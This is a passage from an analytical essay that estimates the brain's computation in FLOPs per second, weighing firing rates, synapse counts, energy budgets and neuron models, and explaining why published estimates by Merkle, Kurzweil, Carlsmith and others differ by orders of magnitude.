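| 50% | 0.16 Hz | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| 80% | 0.24 Hz | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

More failures leave energy for more spikes, so arrivals go up while successful transmissions go down.

For an estimate of computer hardware, there is a better case for counting every arrival. A simulation with random release has to compute whether release occurs at each arrival, even if it doesn't. A simpler simulation might replace random release with its average effect, but it would still add a small amount to the receiving cell's voltage at every arrival. Failures may also be useful. Carlsmith cites work on the benefits of noise in the brain, although he suspects that unreliable synapses mostly save resources. Counting every arrival is the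 safer choice, and at Lennie's failure rate it only doubles the total.

### More synapses mean fewer spikes

Published estimates often take a range for the number of synapses and another for the firing rate, then multiply the two lowest values to get the low end and the two highest to get the high end. This treats the factors as independent, but energy use links them. About half of a spike's energy goes to signals at the receiving synapses, so a neuron with more of these synapses uses more energy per spike and can fire less often on the same energy supply.

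Lennie's figures can be split into a part that stays the same and a part that grows with the number of synapses. Counting only the energy for pumping ions,

> ATP per spike ≈ 1.0 × 10⁹ + 69,000 × synapses per neuron

The table keeps his 19 billion cortical neurons and the energy he leaves for spikes, and changes only the number of synapses.

| Synapses per neuron | Sustainable rate | Arrivals per second in cortex |
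|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.23 Hz | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 17,500 | 0.16 Hz | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 35,000 | 0.10 Hz | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 70,000 | 0.06 Hz | 8 × 10¹³ |

Doubling the synapses per neuron from 17,500 to 35,000 raises the number of arrivals by only about 30%. Each arrival uses at least 69,000 ATP, so the total stays just below 10¹⁴ however many synapses the neurons have. Multiplying the highest synapse count in the table by the highest rate would give 3 × 10¹⁴, almost four times what the available energy supports.

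The upper end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁵ synapses multiplied by 1 Hz, has this problem. He mentions in a note that high synapse counts may be incompatible with high firing rates. If all 10¹⁵ synapses were in the cortex, then by Lennie's figures a rate of 1 Hz would use 1.7 times the cortex's energy supply, before counting resting voltages and upkeep.

### Arrivals per second in the cortex

Lennie's numbers give a joint estimate in which the firing rate and the synapse count fit the same energy budget:

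> 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 0.16 spikes per second ≈ 3 × 10⁹ spikes per second
>
> 3 × 10⁹ spikes per second × 17,500 synapses ≈ 5 × 10¹³ arrivals per second

Lennie's figures give a total about 200 times lower than Merkle's 10¹⁶. Most of the gap comes from the firing rate, since Merkle's is about 60 times higher than Lennie's, while his synapse count is three times higher. At 1 Hz, which is closer to the recordings, spikes would arrive at synapses in the cortex 1.6 × 10¹⁴ times per second with the 2001 synapse count and 3.3 × 10¹⁴ times with Lennie's. Merkle's total is still 30 to 60 times higher.

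These totals cover only the cortex, whereas Merkle's covers the whole brain. If the cerebellum has 10¹³ synapses receiving spikes at 0.5 Hz, the middle estimate for granule cells, it adds 5 × 10¹² arrivals per second, a tenth of the cortical figure from Lennie's numbers. With the ceiling of 4.5 × 10¹³ synapses and the high estimate of 2 Hz, it would add 9 × 10¹³. The cortex and cerebellum together would then have 1.4 × 10¹⁴ arrivals per second, about one-seventieth of Merkle's total.

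## How many computer operations a spike arrival is worth

The simplest estimate is one operation per spike arrival. An arrival moves the receiving cell's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which modellers call its weight. A program can copy this by adding the weight to a stored number that represents the voltage, and one addition is one FLOP. Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per arrival, and his high estimate is 100. That range spans a factor of 100, while the range for the mean firing rate, 0.1 to 3 Hz, spans a factor of 30, so the conversion into FLOPs adds more uncertainty than the rate does.

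Artificial neural networks usually take two FLOPs per connection, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to add the result to a total. Their inputs are graded numbers, which people often compare to firing rates. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a program would only be multiplying the weight by one or zero, and it can skip that step.

### How precise the addition has to be

A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise than synapses appear to be. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used synapse size to estimate how finely synaptic strength varies, because larger synapses have stronger effects. They found at least 26 distinguishable strengths, enough to store 4.7 bits. In 2024 Samavat, Bartol and colleagues revised the estimate to between 4.1 and 4.59 bits, based on 24 distinguishable sizes.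 The two teams share several members, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

A single arrival conveys less than this. Bartol and colleagues note that because release is random, the receiving cell would have to average over several minutes of activity to get the full precision. At 1 Hz, several minutes is hundreds of arrivals.

Other estimates that Carlsmith collected go as low as two distinguishable strengths per synapse. Representing the receiving cell's voltage may take 6 or 7 bits. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic, which distinguishes 256 levels, would be enough. Many chips run much faster at 8 bits than at 32, so a chip's 8-bit speed is the right one to compare with such an estimate.

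### Time course, random release and learning

Real synaptic currents rise and fall over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 book that Carlsmith cites, allows 40 FLOPs per arrival for this time course. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, the neuroscientist agrees that a model without any time course would give wrong results, because it matters whether incoming signals overlap. But he doubts that a program needs the exact shape or has to recompute it each time, and he expects modellers can simplify this step or leave it out.

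Some arithmetic supports him. If the currents at all of a neuron's synapses fade at the same rate, their sum fades at that rate too, so a program can keep one running total for the whole cell. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second receives 10,000 spikes per second in total.

- At 40 FLOPs per arrival, the time course takes 400,000 FLOP/s.
- With a running total, each arrival takes one addition. Making the total rise and fall smoothly takes about four more FLOPs per millisecond for the whole neuron. That makes 14,000 FLOP/s, or 1.4 per arrival.

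This shortcut fails if the current depends on the local voltage, as it does at NMDA receptors, a common type at excitatory synapses.

Random release probably adds few operations. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that drawing a random number from a suitable distribution would take little computation, and most neural network models leave the randomness out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter was less sure, and thought the brain might control release in more complicated ways.

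A synapse's response could also depend on its recent spikes, the ions around it and the mix of chemicals that adjust its strength. Marblestone can imagine a synapse with dozens of internal states, and his best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per arrival. He would find thousands "very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms, all of them noisy.

Learning changes the weights. In the simplest models, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the cells on both sides, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation, because the program runs backwards through the network after each forward run. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly erase old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with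 great uncertainty, that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30.

The slowest forms of learning add little to the estimate. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many synapses, disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of 3 × 10¹⁴ human synapses were replaced that fast, about 12 million would be replaced each second. Each replacement would have to take over 20 million FLOPs to match the total for one FLOP per spike arrival at 1 Hz. Fast changes are harder to leave out, because some learning rules mark a synapse at every spike, even though they adjust its weight only later, if a reward follows.

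Carlsmith's upper budget of 100 FLOPs per spike arrival is more than enough to cover Sarpeshkar's 40. He thinks learning would also fit within 1 to 100 FLOPs. Several of the experts he interviewed agreed, but others were open to much higher numbers. The limit of 100 is a judgement about how much complexity is plausible, and no experiment has measured it.

### What dendrites add

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil allotted 1,000 calculations to each spike arrival to allow for interactions within dendrites. Several inputs on one dendritic branch can together have an effect larger or smaller than their sum, and a branch can produce a spike of its own. The simplest models omit both effects and treat dendrites as only passing inputs to the cell body, which adds them up.

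Carlsmith uses a toy example to show why dendrites might not add much computation. A neuron without dendrites adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, for which he allows 10 FLOPs, making 1,010 in total. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the results are combined at the cell body, the total rises to only 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

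The argument assumes that the program handles every input at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At 1 Hz, 1,000 synapses together receive only one spike per millisecond, and adding its weight takes one FLOP. If the neuron has 100 branches and the program recomputes all of them every millisecond, that takes about 1,100 FLOPs, which is close to Kurzweil's 1,000 per arrival. At 10 Hz, the same work would be spread over ten arrivals, at about 110 FLOPs each, and at 0.1 Hz it would be 11,000 FLOPs per arrival. The number of operations per arrival can therefore depend on the firing rate, although the estimate multiplies the two as separate factors.

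A more efficient program would recompute only the branch that received the spike, and then the cell body. That takes about 22 FLOPs per arrival at any firing rate, well within the amount Carlsmith allows.

Dendritic spikes could be more frequent than ordinary ones. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often during exploration. A neuron that averaged 1 Hz could then have dendrites spiking at 10 Hz. A simulation that includes dendrites would have to compute those spikes, but they don't support Merkle's figure, because a dendritic spike stays inside one cell and causes no arrivals at other cells.

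### Counting arrivals or counting time steps

A program that works only when a spike arrives is event-driven. A clock-driven program updates every synapse at fixed intervals, often every millisecond. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1,000 steps per second, it makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second whatever the neurons are doing. The firing rate drops out of the calculation:

> clock-driven updates ÷ spike arrivals = steps per second ÷ firing rate

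The clock-driven count is 100 times the number of arrivals at Merkle's 10 Hz, 1,000 times at 1 Hz, and 10,000 times at 0.1 Hz. Shortening the step to 0.1 milliseconds multiplies each of these ratios by ten. Two published estimates can therefore differ a thousandfold even when they make the same assumptions about the brain.

Most of those updates are unnecessary if the synapse changes predictably between spikes. Suppose a synapse weakens after each spike and then recovers along an exponential curve. The program can store the time of the last spike and calculate the recovery when the next one arrives, which takes perhaps a dozen FLOPs. At 1 Hz, this calculation replaces 1,000 updates. At that rate, an event-driven program could use up to 1,000 FLOPs per arrival before it did more arithmetic than a clock-driven program that uses one FLOP per update.

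A simulation needs clock-driven updates when something at the synapse keeps responding to signals that the program can't predict. For example, the current through NMDA receptors depends on a local voltage that neighbouring synapses keep changing. Some forms of learning may also need them, if they track calcium or voltage at each synapse. But even these processes may not need updates all the time. If the NMDA current lasts 50 milliseconds and is updated every millisecond, a synapse that receives one spike per second needs 50 updates per second rather than 1,000.

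In other cases, the clock is a feature of the simulator. Chips that multiply large blocks of numbers often process the zeros too, because skipping them is awkward. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem and budgets nothing for silent synapses. That seems right for an estimate of what the brain does, though anyone buying the chips would need enough capacity to process the zeros as well. Large simulations can also mix the two methods. A 2009 simulation that Carlsmith cites updated neurons every millisecond and synapses only when spikes arrived.

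### Working out when a neuron fires

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. The neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that this computation would be "in the noise". The brain does have thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a low firing rate offsets much of that difference, because the program may have to check each neuron 1,000 times per second while each synapse receives only one spike in that time.

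Of the common neuron models, integrate-and-fire models need the least computation. They add up the inputs, let the voltage leak away gradually and produce a spike when the voltage reaches a threshold. Eugene Izhikevich, whose 2004 comparison Carlsmith uses, put their computation at 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The top figure is for Izhikevich's own model, which can reproduce patterns that the plain integrate-and-fire model can't, such as firing that slows under a steady input. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the opening and closing of ion channels, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s.

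A much higher figure comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They fed random spikes to a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. An integrate-and-fire neuron needed a network with only one hidden unit, but the pyramidal neuron needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one layer was enough.

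Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, over a million times as much as an integrate-and-fire model. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre where the work took place, describes the neuron as equivalent to 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons". However, 900 neurons of Izhikevich's type would take only 1.2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, because a simple model neuron does far less arithmetic than a unit in the network.

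Beniaguev and colleagues expected that someone might find a smaller network. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, their original network performs almost as well with four layers as with seven. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the original network's accuracy using about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of roughly 10 million. Their model has slowly fading internal memories, like those of a real neuron. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs on each dendritic branch and needed only 8,104 parameters.

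If Branch-ELM uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, over 1,000 times less than the seven-layer network. The original figure therefore mostly reflected the type of network, and the new one may still be too high. Branch-ELM also works well while simply adding the inputs within each branch, which supports the tree argument. The model got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored which inputs were neighbours on a branch.

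The neuron was still too complicated for the models that used the least computation. Spieler and colleagues measured accuracy as how often a model gave a higher spike probability to a millisecond with a spike than to one without. The integrate-and-fire model scored 91%, compared with 99% for Branch-ELM. A model that scores 91% can still predict many false spikes because real spikes are rare. At 1 Hz, a model that wrongly predicts a spike in 1% of the silent milliseconds produces ten false spikes for every real one.

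Integrate-and-fire models have done better in other tests. One variant predicted 96% of a detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds, and similar models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in real pyramidal neurons. But in the tests on real neurons, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which bypassed most of what dendrites do.

The table compares the FLOP/s required to run each model for 10¹¹ neurons with that required for spike arrivals at 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, counting one FLOP per arrival. The arrivals take 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 0.1 Hz, 3 × 10¹⁴ at 1 Hz and 3 × 10¹⁵ at 10 Hz.

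| Neuron model | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | Multiple of arrivals at 0.1 Hz | At 1 Hz | At 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire type | 0.5–1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 17–43 | 1.7–4.3 | 0.17–0.43 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Branch-ELM | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 7 million | 700,000 |

With integrate-and-fire neurons, the synapses account for most of the computation at Merkle's rate, but the neurons do at 1 Hz or below, so the total is not very sensitive to the firing rate. With Izhikevich's model, a hundredfold increase in the rate raises the total for neurons and arrivals only about threefold, from 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 0.1 Hz to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ at 1 Hz and 4.3 × 10¹⁵ at 10 Hz. At 100 FLOPs per arrival, the rate would matter again, because the synapses would account for most of the total from about 0.1 Hz upwards.

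The larger entries are too high, because most neurons are cerebellar granule cells with only a few inputs each. Applying the seven-layer network only to 20 billion neocortical neurons would reduce its total to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Firing could also be simulated in an event-driven way. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then computing all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOPs for each spike a neuron fires, which is the computation needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At 1 Hz, 10¹¹ neurons would then take 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times less than the continuous version. But some simulations of integrate-and-fire networks need steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to show the right synchronised firing, and the neurons would then take a thousand times more computation than with one-millisecond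 steps.

### Recent evidence on complexity

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) presents new evidence that neurons are simple. Its model predicts whether a neuron is active from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, with no interactions between inputs. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from a mouse hippocampus, the model needed 214 inputs for the typical neuron and explained over 90% of the variability in its activity. The figure was 91% in mouse visual cortex but only 62% in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Multiplying each of 214 inputs by its weight and adding the results every 30 milliseconds, the time window in the hippocampus, takes about 14,000 FLOP/s, almost the same as Izhikevich's model.

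This does not directly contradict the work on the simulated pyramidal neuron. A 30-millisecond window hides much of the timing that a millisecond-by-millisecond prediction has to get right. Lynn's "inputs" are neurons whose activity helps the prediction, and they need not connect to the target cell. Some may share its inputs or receive its output. A neuron might also be capable of complicated functions but behave simply most of the time.

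Those who think simple neuron models miss something important often cite the exclusive-or function, or XOR. A neuron that computes XOR fires if exactly one of two inputs is active, which no single weighted sum with a threshold can do. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendritic spikes that are largest for inputs just strong enough to trigger them and smaller for stronger ones, so two inputs together can have less effect than one. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) cites such results to argue that the simple artificial neuron is a "dramatic" oversimplification. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) also cites XOR in a single neuron, but adds that simple on-off units remain useful in models of whole populations. XOR is weak evidence for a high FLOP count, since a program can compute it with a few additions and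 thresholds.

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built artificial networks with a fixed number of parameters and varied the split between adding neurons and making each neuron more complex. On tests of speech and text, networks did best with neurons of intermediate complexity. When the number of parameters quadrupled, the best design for text went from 512 neurons with 15 internal memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Intermediate complexity was also best when they fixed FLOPs instead of parameters. Complexity inside a neuron can therefore be a good use of computation, which makes one FLOP per arrival look a little low. But we can't infer the brain's own optimum from artificial networks trained on text.

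### What a spike's timing can add

A low firing rate is hard to measure quickly from a single neuron. In 100 milliseconds, about the time Merkle allowed for recognising an image, a neuron firing at 1 Hz has a 10% chance of producing at least one spike, and a neuron firing at 2 Hz has an 18% chance, so one neuron's spike count is poor evidence of whether its rate has doubled. The brain could solve this problem by pooling neurons. A hundred similar neurons would produce about 10 spikes at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one, with random variation of only 3 or 4.

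It could also use the timing of each spike. If a neuron fires at random r times per second, and the receiving cell can tell spikes apart to within a time Δt, then at low rates

> maximum bits per spike ≈ log₂(e ÷ (r × Δt))

A spike timed with 1-millisecond precision can carry at most about 8 bits at a firing rate of 10 Hz, 11 bits at 1 Hz and 15 bits at 0.1 Hz, because rarer spikes are more surprising. The maximum per second still falls, from 81 bits to 11 and then to 1.5. Each tenfold drop in arrivals thus reduces the possible information slightly less, about sevenfold. Real spikes probably carry much less than the maximum, and Zheng and Meister assume 2 bits per spike.

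Researchers don't yet know how much the brain relies on precise spike timing. Barn owls use differences of less than a millisecond to locate sounds. Spieler and colleagues gave their 2023 model spoken digits encoded as spikes by an artificial ear, and its accuracy fell as they grouped the spikes into coarser time bins. But in many experiments firing rates predict behaviour well, and some brain implants work from rates alone. In one simulated network, a single extra spike changed the whole pattern of firing within half a second. Real brains cope with extra spikes all the time, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of every spike. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

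Precise timing does not by itself require more FLOPs per arrival, since adding a weight at the right moment is still one addition. However, a clock-driven program needs ten times as many steps at a precision of 1 millisecond as at 10 milliseconds.

Rate-based models may not take less computation either. Open Philanthropy notes that Marblestone doubts they would save much, and at low firing rates they could take more. A model that updates each synapse every 100 milliseconds, with a multiplication and an addition, takes 20 FLOP/s per synapse, compared with 1 FLOP/s for an event-driven model at 1 Hz. Any savings would have to come from using one unit to represent a group of neurons that carry the same signal.

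## Why published estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Estimates made by Merkle's method range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁹ operations per second. Part of the difference comes from disagreement about the firing rate, but at the extremes more of it comes from what each author counted as an operation.

### What each author multiplied

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early, similar estimate in 1958, using neurons instead of synapses. Merkle, the engineer Mead (in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*) and Freitas later used 10 impulses per second, and Freitas put the brain at "about one teraflop" in 1996. Bostrom used a much higher rate in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), arguing that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. Kurzweil published estimates in 1999 and 2005, Sarpeshkar in 1997 and 2010, and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. In *Non-Destructive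 Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (2012), Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas examined how much data tiny robots would have to handle to monitor a whole living brain.

Most of the inputs in the table come from Carlsmith, whose endnotes quote the authors' calculations. Each total is the product of the inputs and sometimes differs from the figure the author published. The last column shows the total with 1 Hz in place of the author's rate and all other inputs unchanged.

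| Estimate | Synapses | Rate (Hz) | Operations per arrival | Total per second | Unit | Total at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | 10¹⁰ neurons | 14 | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | bits | 10¹⁰ |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | synapse operations | 10¹⁵ |
| Mead, 1990 | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁷ | "complex operations" | 10¹⁶ |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 | 1.6 × 10¹² | FLOPs | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
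| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | synaptic operations | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | "ops" | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | calculations | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | calculations | 10¹⁷ |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | about 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | FLOPs | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Martins and colleagues, 2012 | varies | varies | about 13 | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | bits | – |
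| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | FLOPs | 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, 2020, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ | FLOPs | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, 2020, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ | FLOPs | 10¹⁷ |

Von Neumann's rate is higher than Merkle's, but his total is about 70,000 times lower because he counted 10¹⁰ neurons, while Merkle counted 10¹⁵ synapses. The synapse-based estimates span seven orders of magnitude, from Freitas's to Kurzweil's second. Using 1 Hz for all of them reduces that span only to a little under six, so agreeing on the firing rate would leave most of the gap between Freitas's estimate and Kurzweil's.

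### Bits, words and a missing factor of ten

Mead's estimate contains an arithmetic error. He writes that the brain has about 10¹⁶ synapses, that a pulse reaches each one about ten times per second, and that the brain therefore does 10¹⁶ operations per second. The result should be 10¹⁷. Carlsmith also noticed that something was wrong.

The rest of Mead's article suggests that the synapse count is the misprint. A 1990 microprocessor used 1 watt for 10 million operations per second, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation, and Mead expected at most a hundredfold improvement, to 10⁻⁹ joules. He concludes that the best digital machine would need 10 megawatts to keep up with one brain, which at 10⁻⁹ joules per operation is 10¹⁶ operations per second. A rate of 10¹⁷ would require 100 megawatts. If he meant 10¹⁵ synapses, all the figures in the passage agree, and his inputs are the same as Merkle's.

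Other slips are smaller or concern other methods. Kurzweil's 2005 inputs give 2 × 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second, but he rounds this down to 10¹⁶, so his final figure is 10¹⁹ instead of 2 × 10¹⁹. Bostrom writes 10¹⁷ for 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Sarpeshkar's 1997 text gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses for "each cortex of the brain", while his 2010 text gives the same number for the whole brain. If "each cortex" means each hemisphere, the 1997 total should double. Carlsmith also points out that a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom for a network of spiking neurons appears to be missing a factor of ten. That estimate multiplied synapses by time steps instead of by a firing rate.

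How each author treats bits matters far more than any of these. Freitas gives each spike arrival one bit, which makes 10¹⁴ bits per second, and then divides by 64 to get operations, because the supercomputers of the time worked on 64-bit words. Bostrom gives each signal 5 bits and counts every bit as an operation. Dividing his total by 64 as well would give 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Neither conversion is well justified. A synapse that conveys 5 bits does not obviously do five times as much work as one that conveys a single bit, since adding either signal to a running total takes one addition. Freitas's division, by contrast, can undercount the work, because one 64-bit addition can't process 64 separate arrivals at 64 different synapses unless a programmer can pack them into the same word without the sums interfering.

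### How many orders of magnitude come from each factor

Each estimate is a product of factors, so on a logarithmic scale the difference between any two estimates is the sum of the differences between their factors. The table shows these differences relative to Merkle's estimate. A value of 1 means ten times higher than his, and −1 means ten times lower. The table omits Mead, whose inputs match Merkle's if the misprint is where it seems to be.

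| Compared with Merkle | From synapses | From rate | From operations per arrival | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | −1.0 | +1.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | −1.0 | +1.3 | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
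| Carlsmith, low | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Carlsmith, high | 0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |

Tegmark's estimate differs from Merkle's only in the firing rate. Kurzweil's 1999 total is within a factor of two of Merkle's because he assumes a tenth as many synapses firing twenty times as fast, and the two differences largely cancel. The top of Carlsmith's range is ten times Merkle's total, even though Carlsmith uses a tenth of the rate.

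The estimates at the two ends of Carlsmith's list of simple estimates, Freitas's and Bostrom's, differ by 5.2 orders of magnitude. The treatment of bits accounts for 2.5 of these, the synapse count for 1.7, and the firing rate for 1.0. Carlsmith writes that the variation among the simple estimates comes mainly from the synapse count and the firing rate, which isn't quite right for these two.

Which factor explains most of the spread depends on which estimates are included. Across ten estimates (the seven dated ones above, Merkle's, Mead's with 10¹⁵ synapses, and the midpoint of Carlsmith's ranges on a logarithmic scale), operations per arrival account for about 60% of the variance in the logarithms, the rate for 28% and the number of synapses for 12%. Without the two most extreme estimates, Freitas's and Kurzweil's second, the rate accounts for almost 80% and operations per arrival for 27%,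 while the synapse counts slightly offset the other two factors.

Differences in the firing rate explain most of the disagreement among the mid-range estimates, and differences in the definition of an operation explain most of the rest. With so few estimates, the percentages describe only this list. They do show why someone might attribute the gap between Merkle's and Tegmark's estimates to the firing rate, but not the gap between Freitas's and Kurzweil's.

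### Where the rates came from

Merkle cites a textbook but gives no page number. Mead gives no source for his ten pulses per second, and neither Freitas nor Bostrom gives one in the sentences Carlsmith quotes. Bostrom calls 100 Hz an "average frequency", so he isn't knowingly using a peak. Sarpeshkar's 7.5 Hz is the midpoint of the 5 to 10 Hz range he gives for the cortex. By 2010 he was using 5 Hz and citing a source for it.

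Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second comes, at least in the 2005 version, from a "reset time" of five milliseconds (1 ÷ 0.005 = 200). The reset time is how long a neuron must wait before it can fire again, so its inverse is a maximum rate, not an average. By Lennie's figures, a cortex that averaged 200 Hz would need about 160 times its normal energy.

Von Neumann's 14 per second is the number of distinct "digital impressions" he thought a typical receptor could accept in a second, which he treated as the same number of bits. It is not a count of spikes, so its closeness to Merkle's firing rate is a coincidence.

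The essay *Brain Efficiency* also uses the number ten, assuming that the brain's wiring carries an average of 10 bits per second. Neurons could fire at well below 10 Hz and still carry that much, since a precisely timed spike can carry several bits.

Some writers still use peak rates. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a recent book on AI risk, contrasts transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons, the fastest of which it says fire a hundred times per second. That maximum is too low, although the error hardly affects a comparison with billions. Carlsmith cites recordings from slices of human cortex in which fast-spiking cells averaged as much as 338 Hz and briefly reached 453 Hz.

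NeuWrite West's *Ask a Neuroscientist!* multiplies 100 trillion synapses by a range of firing rates, "< 1Hz to ~200 Hz", instead of choosing one. It gets 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ per second, a 200-fold range that comes entirely from the rate. (The low end uses 1 Hz, although the quoted range goes lower.) The author calls such calculations "absolutely meaningless" because the rate depends so much on what the brain is doing at the time. That goes too far. Activity does shift from moment to moment, but the brain's energy supply rules out nearly all of the range above a few hertz as an average.

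In the table, only Bostrom and Kurzweil assumed rates around 100 Hz, although Carlsmith remarks that earlier estimates often did. Merkle, Mead, Freitas and Sarpeshkar all used rates between 5 and 10 Hz. If these lower rates are mistaken, the more common error is about the size of Merkle's.

### What agreement between estimates is worth

Three authors who use the same firing rate provide three separate pieces of evidence for it only if they each arrived at it independently. Suppose three people each measure a rate, and each result is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, the geometric average of the three results will typically be off by a factor of 3.8, but if all three took the number from a common source, the average will still typically be off by a factor of ten.

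For n estimates whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the number of independent estimates they are worth is

> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine estimates with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between these estimates, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Three authors use 10 impulses per second, and none reports having measured anything. Mead doesn't cite Merkle and may have arrived at the figure on his own, but two people can independently repeat a number that is common knowledge in their field.

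Some of the nine simple estimates also share an author. Sarpeshkar used the same figure of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses from 1997 to 2010, and Kurzweil kept both 10¹⁴ synapses and a rate of 200 across his estimates.

Bostrom, Kurzweil and Tegmark also use the same shortcut to count synapses, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by an average number of connections per neuron. Their averages are 5,000, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively. A single average is risky because granule cells have so few synapses. Kurzweil comes closest to the anatomists' total, apparently because his average happens to be low.

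Carlsmith also notes that the usefulness of these estimates is strongly correlated, because if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. If much of the brain's computing happened without spikes, for example, every estimate based on counting spike arrivals would leave it out, even if their totals agreed.

Freitas's two estimates show how little an author's earlier result may constrain the next. In 1996 he estimated 10¹⁴ bits per second, which he then divided by 64. In 2012 he, Martins and Erlhagen estimated 5.5 × 10¹⁶, about 550 times the undivided figure. They used 43 times as many spike arrivals, and about 13 bits per arrival instead of 1. They gave an uncertainty of about 20%, which may fairly describe the spread in their inputs but can't include whatever made the two estimates differ so much.

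The newer, lower rates deserve the same suspicion. AI Impacts and Carlsmith give similar ranges, but they are not fully independent, because Carlsmith consulted AI Impacts and both rely heavily on Lennie's energy budget. Better support for a low rate comes from methods that could be wrong in opposite directions. Electrode recordings that miss quiet neurons overestimate the average, while Lennie's subtraction could easily underestimate it, and both still put the human cortex well below 10 Hz.

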